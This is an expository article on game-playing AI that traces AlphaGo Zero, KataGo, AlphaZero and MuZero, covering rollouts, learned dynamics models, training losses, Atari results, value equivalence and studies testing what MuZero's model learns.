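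AlphaGo Zero's results against AlphaGo Master don't isolate the effect of removing rollouts. Master used the same network design, training algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero, but it kept the rollouts, started from human games and used hand-made inputs. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat it by 89 games to 11, and any of these differences could account for the result. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185, Master at 4,858, AlphaGo Lee at 3,739 and AlphaGo Zero's raw network at 3,055. A clean test would match two copies of AlphaGo Zero at equal thinking time, one with rollouts and one without, but no such test appears to have been published.

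Wang, Preuss and Plaat (2020), in *Warm-Start AlphaZero Self-Play Search Enhancements*, argued that an untrained network gives the search almost random values, whereas even a random rollout ends in a real result. For the first five rounds of training, they replaced the network's value with the rollout's result or mixed the two, using 6×6 versions of Othello, Connect Four and Gobang (five-in-a-row, shortened here to four). In one variant, the rollout's weight in round i was 1 − i/5, so it fell from 1 to 0 as the network improved. Most of the variants were stronger than the version without rollouts.

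The result supports using rollouts as a temporary aid on small boards. Wang and colleagues expected rollouts to help little once the network was well trained, and they switched them off before that point, so their experiment doesn't show what rollouts would add to a strong Go program.

### Ladders

Removing code can make some knowledge much harder to learn. Ladders, zigzag chases that can cross the whole board, are among the first things a human beginner learns, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training. A short hand-written search easily works out how a ladder ends, because each side has only one or two moves to consider at each step. A rollout can do this too, if its policy keeps threatening capture and escaping. AlphaGo Zero had neither rollouts nor AlphaGo's ladder inputs, so either its network had to learn to recognize the outcome from the stones, or its tree search had to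 follow the chase for dozens of moves.

Later programs had the same weakness. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's open reimplementation of AlphaZero, often mishandled ladders, according to *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025).

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues tested how much information about ladders a network holds before any search. They froze its weights and trained a small extra output to predict whether the chased stones would escape. The stones escaped in half of the ladders in their data and were captured in the rest. With a network of ten residual blocks, the predictions were right 59 percent of the time. The test counted hesitant answers as wrong, so this figure may slightly understate how much information the network held.

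Such a network combines each point with its neighbours, layer after layer. Ten blocks contain twenty of these layers, enough for information to travel from one edge of a 19×19 board to the other, so the difficulty is evidently in working out the chase along the way. Ju and colleagues replaced some of the blocks with transformer blocks, in which every point can draw directly on every other point. Accuracy on ladders rose to 80 percent, still short of what a few lines of search code can achieve. They had trained both networks on human games, so the figures don't measure what self-play teaches.

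### KataGo puts some of the code back

David Wu's open-source program KataGo learns from self-play that starts with random moves, and it uses no rollouts. But it has more hand-written code than AlphaGo Zero, and it learns much faster. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. ELF OpenGo had trained on 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks, so KataGo needed about a fiftieth of the computation. With 1,600 simulations per move on each side, KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo.

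KataGo keeps the exact rules in its search, and its code also calculates facts about the position as inputs to the network. These inputs mark stones that a ladder would capture, moves that would start a successful ladder, and areas that are safe even if their owner passes every turn. They also show how many empty points are next to each chain, up to three. Komi and several rule variations are inputs too. AlphaGo's value network had a komi of 7.5 fixed in its weights, but one KataGo network can play with many values of komi, on boards from 9×9 to 19×19.

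To find the winner of a Go game, the scoring code has to work out who owns each point and by how much the winner is ahead. AlphaGo Zero keeps only the winner, but Wu also trained KataGo's network to predict the ownership and the score. If a player loses because the network misjudged one corner, the errors in its ownership predictions show which corner it was. With only a final result of −1, the network would need many games to learn this.

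Another change concerns the number of simulations. The value output needs many games, because each game supplies only one result, while the policy output needs deep searches that can improve on its first choice. At the start of its main run, KataGo used 600 simulations on a random quarter of turns and 100 on the others, and it trained only on the positions with the larger search. (Wu calls simulations "playouts", but they are not rollouts.)

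Wu tested these ideas by removing them one at a time in runs of about two days. The last column shows how much longer the program would have needed to train without each one to reach the same strength.

| Component removed | Elo | Training time |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 1329 | 1.00× |
| Ownership and score predictions | 1139 | 1.65× |
| Layers that pool information from the whole board | 1153 | 1.60× |
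| Go-specific inputs and passing rules | 1168 | 1.55× |
| Mixed search sizes | 1242 | 1.37× |
| Prediction of the opponent's reply | 1255 | 1.30× |
| Forced exploration, later removed from the training targets | 1276 | 1.25× |

The factors multiply to about 9, so they don't explain the whole fifty-fold saving. Wu suspects that several effects would have grown in longer runs, and differences in infrastructure probably matter too. The Go-specific inputs helped noticeably but account for only part of the gain, and Wu didn't test the ladder inputs separately. The ablations don't measure the effect of rollouts, since every version ran without them.

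KataGo was still among the strongest open-source Go programs in 2026, although *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed that opponents trained to exploit it can beat it. Since 2020 volunteers have generated the training games on their own computers, and by November 2026 there were more than 106 million of them, according to the project's site. The project began switching its self-play to transformer networks in August 2026, and its highest-rated network is now a transformer.

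### Chess, shogi and the knowledge still built in

AlphaZero applied AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Chess and shogi suit the method less well because a pawn's moves depend on where it stands, a queen can cross the board in one move, and games can be drawn. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) therefore made v an estimate of the expected result, counting a draw as 0. They stopped using rotated and reflected copies of positions, which are valid in Go but not in chess. They also dropped the 55 percent test and always generated games with the latest weights.

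The search settings were the same for all three games, apart from the scale of the exploration noise. Each game had its own network, trained through self-play that used 800 simulations per move and ran on 5,000 TPUs.

| Game | Opponent | Training time | Training games | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chess | Stockfish | 9 hours | 44 million | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 12 hours | 24 million | 90 | 2 | 8 |
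| Go | AlphaGo Zero, 3-day version | 34 hours | 21 million | 60 | – | 40 |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs with hand-made evaluation formulas. Each side had one minute per move. Stockfish examined about 70 million positions per second and AlphaZero about 80,000. Chess programs based on MCTS had been much weaker than programs like Stockfish, which take the score of the best move at each turn and pass it up the tree. With a neural network, that approach can pass its largest error to the root. AlphaZero averages many evaluations, so some of the errors cancel. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is why MCTS works well with a network.

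They also published a list of all the game knowledge that remained in AlphaZero:

1. The inputs and outputs are grids that match the shape of the board.
2. The search has the exact rules, which it uses to produce new positions, recognize the end of a game and score it.
3. The rules also shape the inputs, such as castling rights and repeated positions, and the outputs, such as how pieces move and promote.
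4. The typical number of legal moves sets the scale of the exploration noise.
5. Chess and shogi games that go on too long count as draws, and overlong Go games are scored as they stand.

AlphaZero also applies the rules to the policy output. In chess, the network assigns probabilities to 4,672 moves, of which about 35 are legal in a typical position. AlphaZero's code sets the probabilities of the illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest, so the network never has to learn which moves are legal.

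## Replacing the rules inside the search with a learned model

AlphaZero's search applied the rules of the game hundreds of times before every move. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, runs much the same search without those rules. Its network turns the current position into a large set of numbers, called a hidden state, and computes a new hidden state for each move that the search tries. With this learned model, MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and the same algorithm set a new record on 57 Atari games.

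### From predicting screens to predicting values

The most direct way to replace a simulator is to train a network to reproduce its output. In an Atari game, that means predicting the next screen from the current screen and the joystick action. Researchers had built such models, but Schrittwieser and colleagues report that these models performed worse than model-free programs, which learn good actions from experience without predicting consequences. A model of the screen uses most of its capacity on details that may have no effect on the score. Its errors can also build up, because the program feeds each predicted screen back into the model to predict the next one.

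Several groups tried leaving the screen out. Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, started from value iteration, a classic planning method that keeps recalculating the value of every state:

V(s) ← max over a of [R(s,a) + γ·Σ P(s′|s,a)·V(s′)]

Here R is the immediate reward, P the probability of each next state s′, and γ a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. On a map, one round of this calculation has the same form as a convolutional layer followed by a maximum over the actions. A network can therefore contain the planning method and learn R and P as ordinary weights. Training evaluates only the final action, so the learned rewards and transitions don't have to match the true ones. The method recalculates every state in every round, which limits it to problems with few states, such as small maps.

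The predictron went further and used internal states that did not have to match real ones. In *The Predictron*, Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues (2016) encoded the input as an internal state and then applied one network to it repeatedly. Each application produced a reward, a discount and a new internal state, and the program combined these into a single prediction of the total future reward. Training compared only that total with what really happened. In one test, the predictron predicted the path a fixed policy would take through a 13×13 maze. It built up the path piece by piece, often covering several real steps in one internal step. But the predictron had no actions, so it could not choose between moves.

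*Value Prediction Network* (Oh, Singh and Lee, 2017) added actions to the learned model. It trained an abstract state to predict the reward and value that would follow each action, and used those predictions to search a few steps ahead. The paper compared this program with a similar one that predicted the next observation, in a small game about collecting objects in a maze. When the game was fully predictable, the two scored 9.29 and 9.30 respectively. When the objects moved at random, the value-predicting program scored 8.11 and the observation-predicting one 7.55, slightly less than a simple rule of always going to the nearest object. The observation-predicting program tended to predict a blurred average of the possible next maps, and the value of that blurred map differs from the average value of the possible maps.

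The value prediction network, looking three steps ahead, also beat a version of DQN, DeepMind's model-free Atari program, on 7 of 9 Atari games. Schrittwieser and colleagues call it perhaps the closest precursor to MuZero. However, it had no policy network, and its short lookahead search followed at most four options per step.

### Three functions in place of a simulator

MuZero's model consists of three functions, each a neural network:

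- The representation function h encodes the observations so far as the first hidden state: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t).
- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and an action, and computes the reward and the next hidden state: r^k, s^k = g(s^(k−1), a^k).
- The prediction function f takes a hidden state and gives move probabilities and a value: p^k, v^k = f(s^k).

The subscript t counts real moves in the game, and the superscript k counts imagined moves after the current one. The function f has the same role as AlphaZero's combined policy and value network, and g replaces the simulator.

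In Go, the hidden state is 256 grids of 19×19 numbers. The action goes into g as one more grid, with a 1 at the point where the stone is played and 0 everywhere else. For Atari, h shrinks the last 32 screens and the last 32 actions to 256 grids of 6×6 numbers. The functions h and g each have 16 residual blocks, and f adds only a few layers.

### The search over hidden states

Before each move, h encodes the real position once to make the root of the search tree. Each simulation then goes down the tree by choosing the action with the highest

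Q̄ + P·(√ΣN/(1 + N))·(c₁ + log((ΣN + c₂ + 1)/c₂))

where Q̄ is the action's average value rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and P, N and ΣN are the move probability and visit counts from AlphaGo Zero's formula. The constants are c₁ = 1.25 and c₂ = 19,652. After 800 visits the logarithm has added only 0.04 to c₁, so in a search of normal length the formula is almost the same as AlphaGo Zero's.

The program stores every hidden state and reward when it first computes them, and later simulations look them up. Each simulation follows a path until it reaches an action the search has not tried. One call to g then gives the reward and the new hidden state, and one call to f gives the new state's value and move probabilities. A search of 800 simulations therefore needs at most 800 calls to g and no calls to the game's rules.

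AlphaZero's search only had to pass a predicted result back up the tree. In Atari games points arrive throughout play, so MuZero's search also has to add up the rewards along the path. Suppose a simulation takes two actions from the root. The model predicts a reward of 0 for the first action and 1 for the second, and gives the state after them a value of 5. With a discount of 0.9, the return from the root is

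G = 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.9² × 5 = 0 + 0.9 + 4.05 = 4.95

If the search has already tried the first action three times, with an average return of 4.15, the action's new average is (3 × 4.15 + 4.95)/4 = 4.35. The second action starts one step later, so its return is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5.

An average of 4.35 can't go straight into the selection formula, because scores in one game may run to 20 and in another to a million. The program rescales it using the lowest and highest values found so far in the tree. If these are 2 and 7, then Q̄ = (4.35 − 2)/(7 − 2) = 0.47. The programmer therefore doesn't have to specify each game's score range. In board games the discount is 1 and there are no rewards before the end, so the backup is the same as AlphaZero's.

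### Training by unrolling the model

The training data come from real games. At each turn MuZero searches, plays a move in the real environment, and stores the observation, the action and the reward u that followed, together with the search's visit proportions π and its estimate ν of the position's value. A training step then goes as follows:

1. Pick a stored position t and encode it with h.
2. Apply g five times in a row, giving it the five actions that the program actually played after t.
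3. Apply f to the first hidden state and to each of the five that follow it.
4. Compare every prediction with the stored record of the same moment in the real game.
5. Adjust the weights of h, g and f together to reduce the total error.

With K = 5, the complete loss is

L(θ) = E₀ + E₁ + … + E_K + c‖θ‖²

where the error at each step k is

E_k = D_r(r^k, u_(t+k)) + D_v(v^k, z_(t+k)) + D_p(p^k, π_(t+k))

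D_r, D_v and D_p measure how far the predicted reward, value and policy are from their targets, and c‖θ‖² is the same penalty on large weights as in AlphaGo Zero. The reward term matters only from k = 1, because h predicts no reward. With K = 0, the loss is like AlphaZero's. Unlike AlphaZero's network, MuZero's must also predict the results of later searches from the old position and the moves played since.

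In board games the value target z is the final result, and Schrittwieser and colleagues leave out the reward term. An Atari game can last 30 minutes, so there they add up ten steps of real rewards and then use the search's own estimate:

z_t = u_(t+1) + γu_(t+2) + … + γ⁹u_(t+10) + γ¹⁰ν_(t+10), with γ = 0.997

For board games, D_v is the squared error, as in AlphaZero. That worked less well in Atari, where the best score is 21 in Pong and over a million in Atlantis. For Atari, the program compresses large numbers, so that 10,000 becomes about 109, and the network assigns probabilities to the whole numbers from −300 to 300. A compressed target of 3.7, for example, becomes a probability of 0.3 on 3 and 0.7 on 4, and the loss is the cross-entropy. Schrittwieser (2020) explains in *MuZero Intuition* that the size of the updates then no longer depends on the size of the scores.

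Every error also passes back through the calculations that produced it. If the value predicted after five moves is wrong, training adjusts the weights of f, h, and g, which was applied five times. The representation function therefore learns to encode the information g uses several moves later. To stop the later steps from dominating training, the program scales down their errors and halves the training signal each time it passes back through g.

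### Why a hidden state need not resemble a board

The loss doesn't compare hidden states with boards or screens. It also doesn't compare the hidden state g computes for a future position with the one h computes when the game reaches that position. These two hidden states can be very different, as long as f and g make the right predictions from both.

Two Go positions might differ only in how some stones lie in a corner that neither side can change any more. If every continuation has the same best moves and the same winner in both, the training targets are the same too. A model that had to reproduce the board would need to keep the positions apart, but MuZero's could give them the same hidden state without increasing its training loss. MuZero is trained for value equivalence, which means that the model gives the right values even if it gets other things wrong.

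The loss also leaves the network free to keep the whole board in its hidden state. For Go, that state holds 92,416 numbers, far more than it takes to describe the board's 361 points. The design makes a board-like layout convenient, since the hidden state has the shape of the board and the network receives each move as a mark at its own point. Researchers have to examine trained networks to find out what the hidden states contain.

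### What replaced the rules

AlphaZero's search used the rules to find the next position, exclude illegal moves and recognize the end of the game. MuZero uses its learned model for all three inside the search tree.

The function g computes the next position. This is much slower than using the game's rules, since updating a Go board takes a tiny fraction of the time needed to run 16 residual blocks. The search is still about as fast as AlphaZero's because the large network, which AlphaZero used to evaluate positions, is now in g, and the function that evaluates them, f, is small.

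MuZero has no code to exclude illegal moves below the root, so it relies on the network to give them almost no probability. In a typical chess position, the network has to rule out more than 4,600 moves. It can learn to do this because the program removes illegal moves at the root of every search. Those moves never receive a visit there, so their share of π is always zero and training pushes their probabilities down. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that the network learns this quickly. But g trains only on moves that were actually played, so if the search tries an illegal move, the model still computes a next state, which may be meaningless.

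When AlphaZero's search reached a finished game, it used the exact result. MuZero's search doesn't check whether the game has ended, so even at checkmate it uses the network's estimate, which is usually close, and it can continue past the end. Training therefore treats a finished game as a state that continues forever without change. If the program picks a training position two moves before the end, the last three of its five unrolled steps lie beyond the end, and the network learns to keep predicting the same value for them.

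### What the programmers still supplied

*MuZero*, DeepMind's announcement (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020), describes the program as mastering these games "without needing to be told the rules". This is true of the search below the root, but the complete system still received a good deal of information about each game.

- *Legal moves at the root.* The real environment lists them before each search. This is convenient but not essential. According to Schrittwieser, MuZero can also run without the list, in which case it learns that illegal moves lead to low values. The environment must then respond to an illegal move in some way, for example by declaring the game lost.
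- *The form of the inputs and actions.* The grids match the board. A chess move, for instance, enters g as eight grids, which give the square that the piece leaves, the square it goes to, whether that square is on the board, and the type of promotion. One rule of chess also determined the size of the input. Schrittwieser and colleagues extended the history from 8 board states to 100 so that the network could predict draws correctly. A player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, which is 100 moves in all.
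- *The search procedure.* People wrote the selection formula, the backup and the loop around them. In board games the code also contains the fact that the players take turns and want opposite results.
- *The referee.* Every training game took place in the real environment, which applied each move and decided who had won.

The simulator's most important role is refereeing the games the program plays, because the model gets all its information about the rules from them. In Go, chess and shogi, the program kept the latest million games to train on. It no longer needed the exact simulator to look ahead, but it could learn to look ahead without it only because the simulator had first run a very large number of games.

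### Results in board games

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with both programs using 800 simulations per move. In the Go search, MuZero used 16 residual blocks of computation for each new node, while AlphaZero used 20. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that MuZero's hidden states store the results of earlier computation, whereas AlphaZero analysed each new board from the beginning. A MuZero state four moves deep has passed through the representation network h once and the dynamics network g four times. That is 80 blocks in total, 64 of which were already done at earlier nodes. The experiment didn't test this explanation separately.

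The MuZero team also tested whether the learned model would still work in longer searches. The network had trained on searches of about 0.1 seconds and on only five unrolled steps, and an error that is harmless a few moves ahead might ruin a much deeper search. The team gave the fully trained programs up to 10 seconds per move, or around 80,000 simulations at the same speed. MuZero gained as much from the extra time as AlphaZero did with its perfect simulator. The 2020 announcement reports a gain of more than 1,000 Elo points as the time per move rose from 0.1 to 50 seconds.

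This is good evidence that errors in the model don't limit the strength of the search in Go, at least over that range. It is weaker evidence that the model is accurate, because the test compared two complete programs with different networks and measured only playing strength. It would miss errors in positions that rarely come up or that the search soon abandons.

For each board game, MuZero used 1,000 of Google's third-generation TPUs for self-play and 16 to train the network. AlphaZero had used 5,000 for self-play, but those were from an earlier generation, so the numbers don't show which program needed less computation. Each Atari game took only 40 TPUs, partly because MuZero ran 50 simulations per move there instead of 800.

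### Results in Atari games

Researchers usually report Atari scores as percentages, with random play at 0 and a human tester at 100. In Ms. Pac-Man, random play scores 307, the human 6,952 and MuZero 243,401, so MuZero's percentage is (243,401 − 307)/(6,952 − 307), or about 3,660 percent. MuZero's median over the 57 games was 2,041 percent, compared with 1,921 percent for R2D2, the best earlier program, which was model-free. MuZero trained on 20 billion screens per game in 12 hours, and R2D2 on 37.5 billion in five days. A variant of MuZero that searched stored games again with newer weights reached a median of 731 percent after training on only 200 million screens.

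A median conceals the failures. MuZero scored below the human tester in six games:

| Game | Random play | Human | R2D2 | MuZero |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 2,061 | 0 |
| Pitfall | −229 | 6,464 | 0 | 0 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 5,323 | 15,300 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −30,022 | −29,968 |
| Solaris | 1,236 | 12,327 | 3,787 | 57 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,188 | 1,971 | 0 |

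In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down ladders, jump over a skull and reach a key before scoring any points. A program that has never reached the key has only received rewards of zero, so its model predicts zero for every action, and searching that model gives no reason to prefer any move. This is probably why MuZero scored zero. Even when Schrittwieser and colleagues started it from positions that human players had reached, it averaged only 57 points. Using a real simulator in the search wouldn't have been enough to solve the problem, because 50 simulations can't reach far enough ahead to find the key.

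The scores for individual games also depend a lot on luck in training. Schrittwieser and colleagues repeated the training for five games. In Q\*bert the runs averaged 237,394 points with a standard deviation of 193,266, while the main results list 72,276. Scores in Ms. Pac-Man varied much less, averaging 210,060 with a standard deviation of 15,521. A small difference between two programs in a single game is therefore weak evidence that one is better, though the median over 57 games should be more reliable.

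Searching longer helped much less in Atari than in Go. The average score rose slightly up to about 100 simulations per move, levelled off, and then declined slightly in much longer searches. Schrittwieser and colleagues think the Atari model is probably less accurate than the Go model. Another explanation is that most of these games may need little planning, in which case longer searches would soon stop helping even with a perfect model. Separating the two explanations would require running the same search with the real Atari simulator in place of g. Schrittwieser and colleagues made this kind of comparison only for Go.

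Search mattered for training. A version of MuZero with the same size network but no search, trained with R2D2's model-free method, learned Ms. Pac-Man more slowly than MuZero and ended with a much lower score, about the same as R2D2's. With search, MuZero learned an effective policy using as few as six simulations per move, too few to try all eight of the game's possible actions.

### Chance and large sets of actions

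For a given state and action, g always produces the same next state. That suits Go and chess, but in backgammon the next position also depends on the dice. Stochastic MuZero, described by Schrittwieser (2022) in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, therefore splits each step in two. It first computes the situation after the player's action but before any chance event, then predicts a probability for each possible chance outcome. Without being given a list of outcomes, it learned to use 21 in backgammon, the number of different rolls of two dice, and only one in Go, where nothing is random. In backgammon it played better than GNU Backgammon's Grandmaster setting while searching far fewer positions. In 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random, it did much better than the original MuZero. Hung Guei's (2022) doctoral dissertation, *On Reinforcement Learning for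 the Game of 2048*, gives Stochastic MuZero's average score as about 510,000 and calls this comparable to other learning methods, which had the exact rules of the game.

The original search also has to list every action at every node. A simulated human body with 21 joints has more than 10 billion combinations of movements even if each joint has only three settings. Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021) introduced Sampled MuZero in *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*. Its search considers only a small sample of actions, drawn mostly from those the policy network favours. Because a favoured action is already more likely to enter the sample, also giving it a high P would count its probability twice. Sampled MuZero corrects for this by dividing P by the probability of drawing the action. In Go, sampling 50 of the 362 possible moves came close to the performance of the full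 search, although the researchers trained only one network for each sample size. The method also learned to control a simulated body with 56 separate movements.

### How much was still built in

The psychologist Gary Marcus had already questioned how much AlphaZero and its predecessors learned for themselves. DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as starting "tabula rasa", a blank slate. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) replied that a system's abilities depend on experience and also on its built-in algorithms, knowledge and ways of representing things, and that these programs had plenty of all three. Their programmers had supplied the tree search, the structure of the board and the rules, and had chosen convolutional layers, which apply the same pattern detector everywhere on the board.

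Marcus contrasted the Go programs with DQN, DeepMind's 2015 Atari program, which had no rules, no tree search and no inputs designed for a particular game. He assumed that DQN could not have mastered Go, although he knew of no published test. From this he inferred that the Go programs owed part of their strength to what people had built in. He also thought DeepMind was unlikely to be as successful if it removed more human knowledge.

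MuZero removed the rules from the search without losing strength, so he was wrong about that. It kept everything else on his list: the tree search, the convolutional layers, the board-shaped grids, and the rules themselves in the training games. MuZero's results give some support to his claim about tree search, since the version trained without search did much worse in Ms. Pac-Man. However, that experiment covered only one game and also changed the training target.

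MuZero handles both board games and Atari with a single algorithm, although he had also expected such a system to need more built-in machinery than a program for either kind of game. It combines the tree search of board-game programs with the raw screen input of Atari programs, but its search needs no rules for either. The input format, the number of simulations and the form of the loss still differ between the two.

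Marcus's comparison with people is harder to answer. A person can learn the rules of a new board game in a few minutes and then play it on a board of another size. MuZero trained a separate network for each game, so nothing it learned in chess carried over to shogi.

He also denied that a program is better just because it has less built in, and KataGo, which learned quickly with the help of extra hand-written code, supports his view. The rules of Go fit into a short, reliable program, so a Go programmer has little practical reason to replace them with a learned model. A learned model is more useful where nobody can write such a program, provided the real environment can supply enough experience to train it.

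## Testing what the learned model has captured

MuZero's playing strength is weak evidence that its learned model is accurate for moves the search rarely considers. An exact simulator applies the rules to bad moves as reliably as to good ones, so anyone who wants to replace it with a learned model needs to know where that model goes wrong.

### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define what a model must get right to be useful for planning. Take a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to every state. A Bellman update replaces each state's number with the expected reward for the next step plus the discounted number of the state that follows:

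T_π v(s) = E[r(s,a) + γ·v(s′)]

The policy chooses the action a, the environment determines the reward r and the next state s′, and γ is the discount. The same calculation with the model's rewards and next states gives T̃_π v. For a set of policies Π and a set of functions F, the model is value equivalent to the environment if

T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in F.

Larger sets of policies and functions rule out more models. If the sets contain every policy and every function, only a perfect model of the environment passes. This is stricter than planning requires, because the model would have to predict even the clouds in the background of a game screen.

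*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) compares the model with the real environment only on the long-run values of policies. If v_π is the real value of following policy π and ṽ_π is its value inside the model, the model is proper value equivalent when ṽ_π = v_π for every π in a chosen set Π. Such a model can ignore details that don't affect these values, such as background clouds. It can even get movement wrong. In a small world of four connected rooms, one model made diagonal moves that the environment forbids, yet it gave every policy the right value.

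A model can be right for one policy and wrong for another. Suppose a player makes a single choice between left and right. In reality, going left scores 0 or 2 points with equal probability, and going right scores 3. The model predicts exactly 1 point for left and 0 for right.

| Policy | Real value | Value in the model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Always left | 1 | 1 |
| Always right | 3 | 0 |
| Left or right with equal probability | 2 | 0.5 |

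The model is value equivalent for the policy that always goes left. It has the wrong distribution of rewards for going left, but this does no harm because the average is correct. Its underestimate of the reward for going right does matter, because a search in this model chooses left and gets 2 fewer points on average. Underestimates can also last longer than overestimates, because a program that never goes right collects no data that would correct the error. If the model had predicted 5 points for going right, the program would have tried it, received 3 and learned from the result.

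Grimm and colleagues prove that the best policy in the model is also the best in the real environment if the model is proper value equivalent for all deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in a given state. Leaving out a single policy can break the guarantee, because that policy may be the best one. An environment with only 10 states and 4 actions has 4¹⁰, or about a million, deterministic policies.

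MuZero's training loss gives a much weaker guarantee. For a simplified version of the loss L, Grimm and colleagues show that

C·E[L] ≥ ‖v_π − T̃_π^K v_π‖²

where C is a constant, K is the number of unrolled steps, and π is the policy that plays the training games. To compute the right-hand side, start from the true values of π, apply K updates with the model, and measure how far the result is from the true values. A low loss therefore forces the model to be nearly right about π, but only about π. The proof uses squared errors, leaves out the move-prediction term, and assumes that the search's value estimates equal the network's own and that errors in the values are spread fairly evenly over the states.

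Grimm and colleagues therefore stored earlier policies with their value functions and trained MuZero's model to be accurate for those policies too. The median score over 57 Atari games rose by a small but significant amount in runs of 500 million screens per game. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) looks for provable guarantees for MuZero-style models in a simpler setting, where the dynamics are linear, the noise is Gaussian and the costs are quadratic. Board games and Atari don't meet those conditions, so researchers still need experiments to find out what a model has learned there.

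### Where researchers have run the tests

Four studies have examined trained MuZero models: *Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil et al., 2021), *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen et al., 2020), *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland et al., 2023), and *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju et al., 2024).

| Study | Tasks | Scale |
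|---|---|---|
| de Vries and colleagues | Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), Mountain Car (rocking a car out of a valley) | Two-layer networks, hidden states of 4 or 8 numbers |
| Hamrick and colleagues | Ms. Pac-Man, Hero, Minipacman, Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), 9×9 Go, three tasks of controlling simulated bodies | Mostly ten training runs per task, 10 to 150 simulations per move |
| He and colleagues | Cart Pole, Lunar Lander, Breakout | 30 trained agents each in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, 20 in Breakout |
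| Guei and colleagues | 9×9 Go, 15×15 Gomoku (five-in-a-row), Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong | One main model per game, two or three residual blocks, 16 or 18 simulations per move |

None of these studies tested 19×19 Go, chess or shogi, and none tested a board-game network close in size to DeepMind's, which had 16 residual blocks in the dynamics function alone.

### Compare predictions with reality at growing depth

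The most direct test takes a state from real play, encodes it, and applies the dynamics function g to a sequence of n actions. The tester then carries out the same actions in the real environment and compares the rewards. He and colleagues measure

error = |(r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ) − (r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹r̂ₙ)|

where r is a real reward and r̂ a predicted one. They began with the actions that the agent itself would choose. The error was close to zero over short sequences and grew steadily with n, up to the depth used in training, which was ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. MuZero's loss is supposed to make the model right about this very policy at these very depths, so the models were not fully value equivalent even for the policy that produced their data.

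Guei and colleagues ran the model much further, from the first move of a game to the last. Errors built up in all five games, but generally less in the board games than in Atari. Some errors levelled off after about 100 steps in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man. Errors were also larger for positions from early in training, which the final program no longer reached in its own games.

MuZero's search can continue past the end of a game, and the model did better than expected there. In Gomoku, its predicted values stayed accurate for about ten moves after the game ended, twice as many steps as the model was unrolled in training.

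Comparing hidden states is a poor way to test MuZero's learned model. De Vries and colleagues encoded every observation in a Mountain Car run with the representation function, then encoded only the first and let the dynamics function predict the later hidden states. The two paths lay in completely different regions of the hidden space. MuZero's loss doesn't require them to match, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the predictions are wrong. But when one situation has two hidden states, the network has to learn about it twice. When the researchers added a penalty for the gap, agents learned faster in Mountain Car, where rewards are rare, but not in Cart Pole.

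They also tested whether the model was accurate enough to act on by "blindfolding" the agent, so that it saw the real state only once every so many steps and relied on the model in between. All the agents still solved Mountain Car with one observation every 10 steps, although they had trained on only three unrolled steps. One agent with the added penalty succeeded with 200 steps between observations. Each result comes from a single run, and Mountain Car's real state is just two numbers, position and velocity.

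### Score actions the program rarely chooses

A model can predict its own agent's play well and still be useless for judging alternatives. To test for this, Jinke He and colleagues listed every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in Lunar Lander and Breakout. They ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them and measured the model's error on each. In all three tasks, the error was larger for less likely sequences. This pattern became clearer as training went on, possibly because the agent's choices became more predictable and its data less varied.

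Many of those sequences are poor, so errors on them might not matter. He and colleagues therefore also saved each agent at several points in training and used the model from one point to evaluate the policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy saved at the same point. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. If a model's predictions don't rank a better policy higher, searching more deeply with that model won't find it. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps were too few for the policies' rewards to differ.

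### Search without the learned policy

In MuZero's search, the policy network gives each action a probability P, which directs most simulations to the high-probability actions. Setting P to the same value for every action removes this guidance and tests whether the model can support a search that explores freely. The tester also needs to run the same search with the real simulator for comparison, because an unguided search may fail even with a perfect model.

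He et al. made this comparison and also replaced the value network with random rollouts inside the model, so that good value estimates couldn't hide the model's errors. In Cart Pole, free search with the learned model worked to some extent but did much worse than with the real simulator. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely.

With the policy network restored and enough simulations, searching the learned model now beat the raw policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than searching with the real simulator did. In Breakout, the search never beat the raw policy. In Cart Pole, the model's errors along the paths that the search followed were smaller when the policy network guided it. The policy network in MuZero therefore also keeps the search where the model is more accurate, which AlphaZero didn't need.

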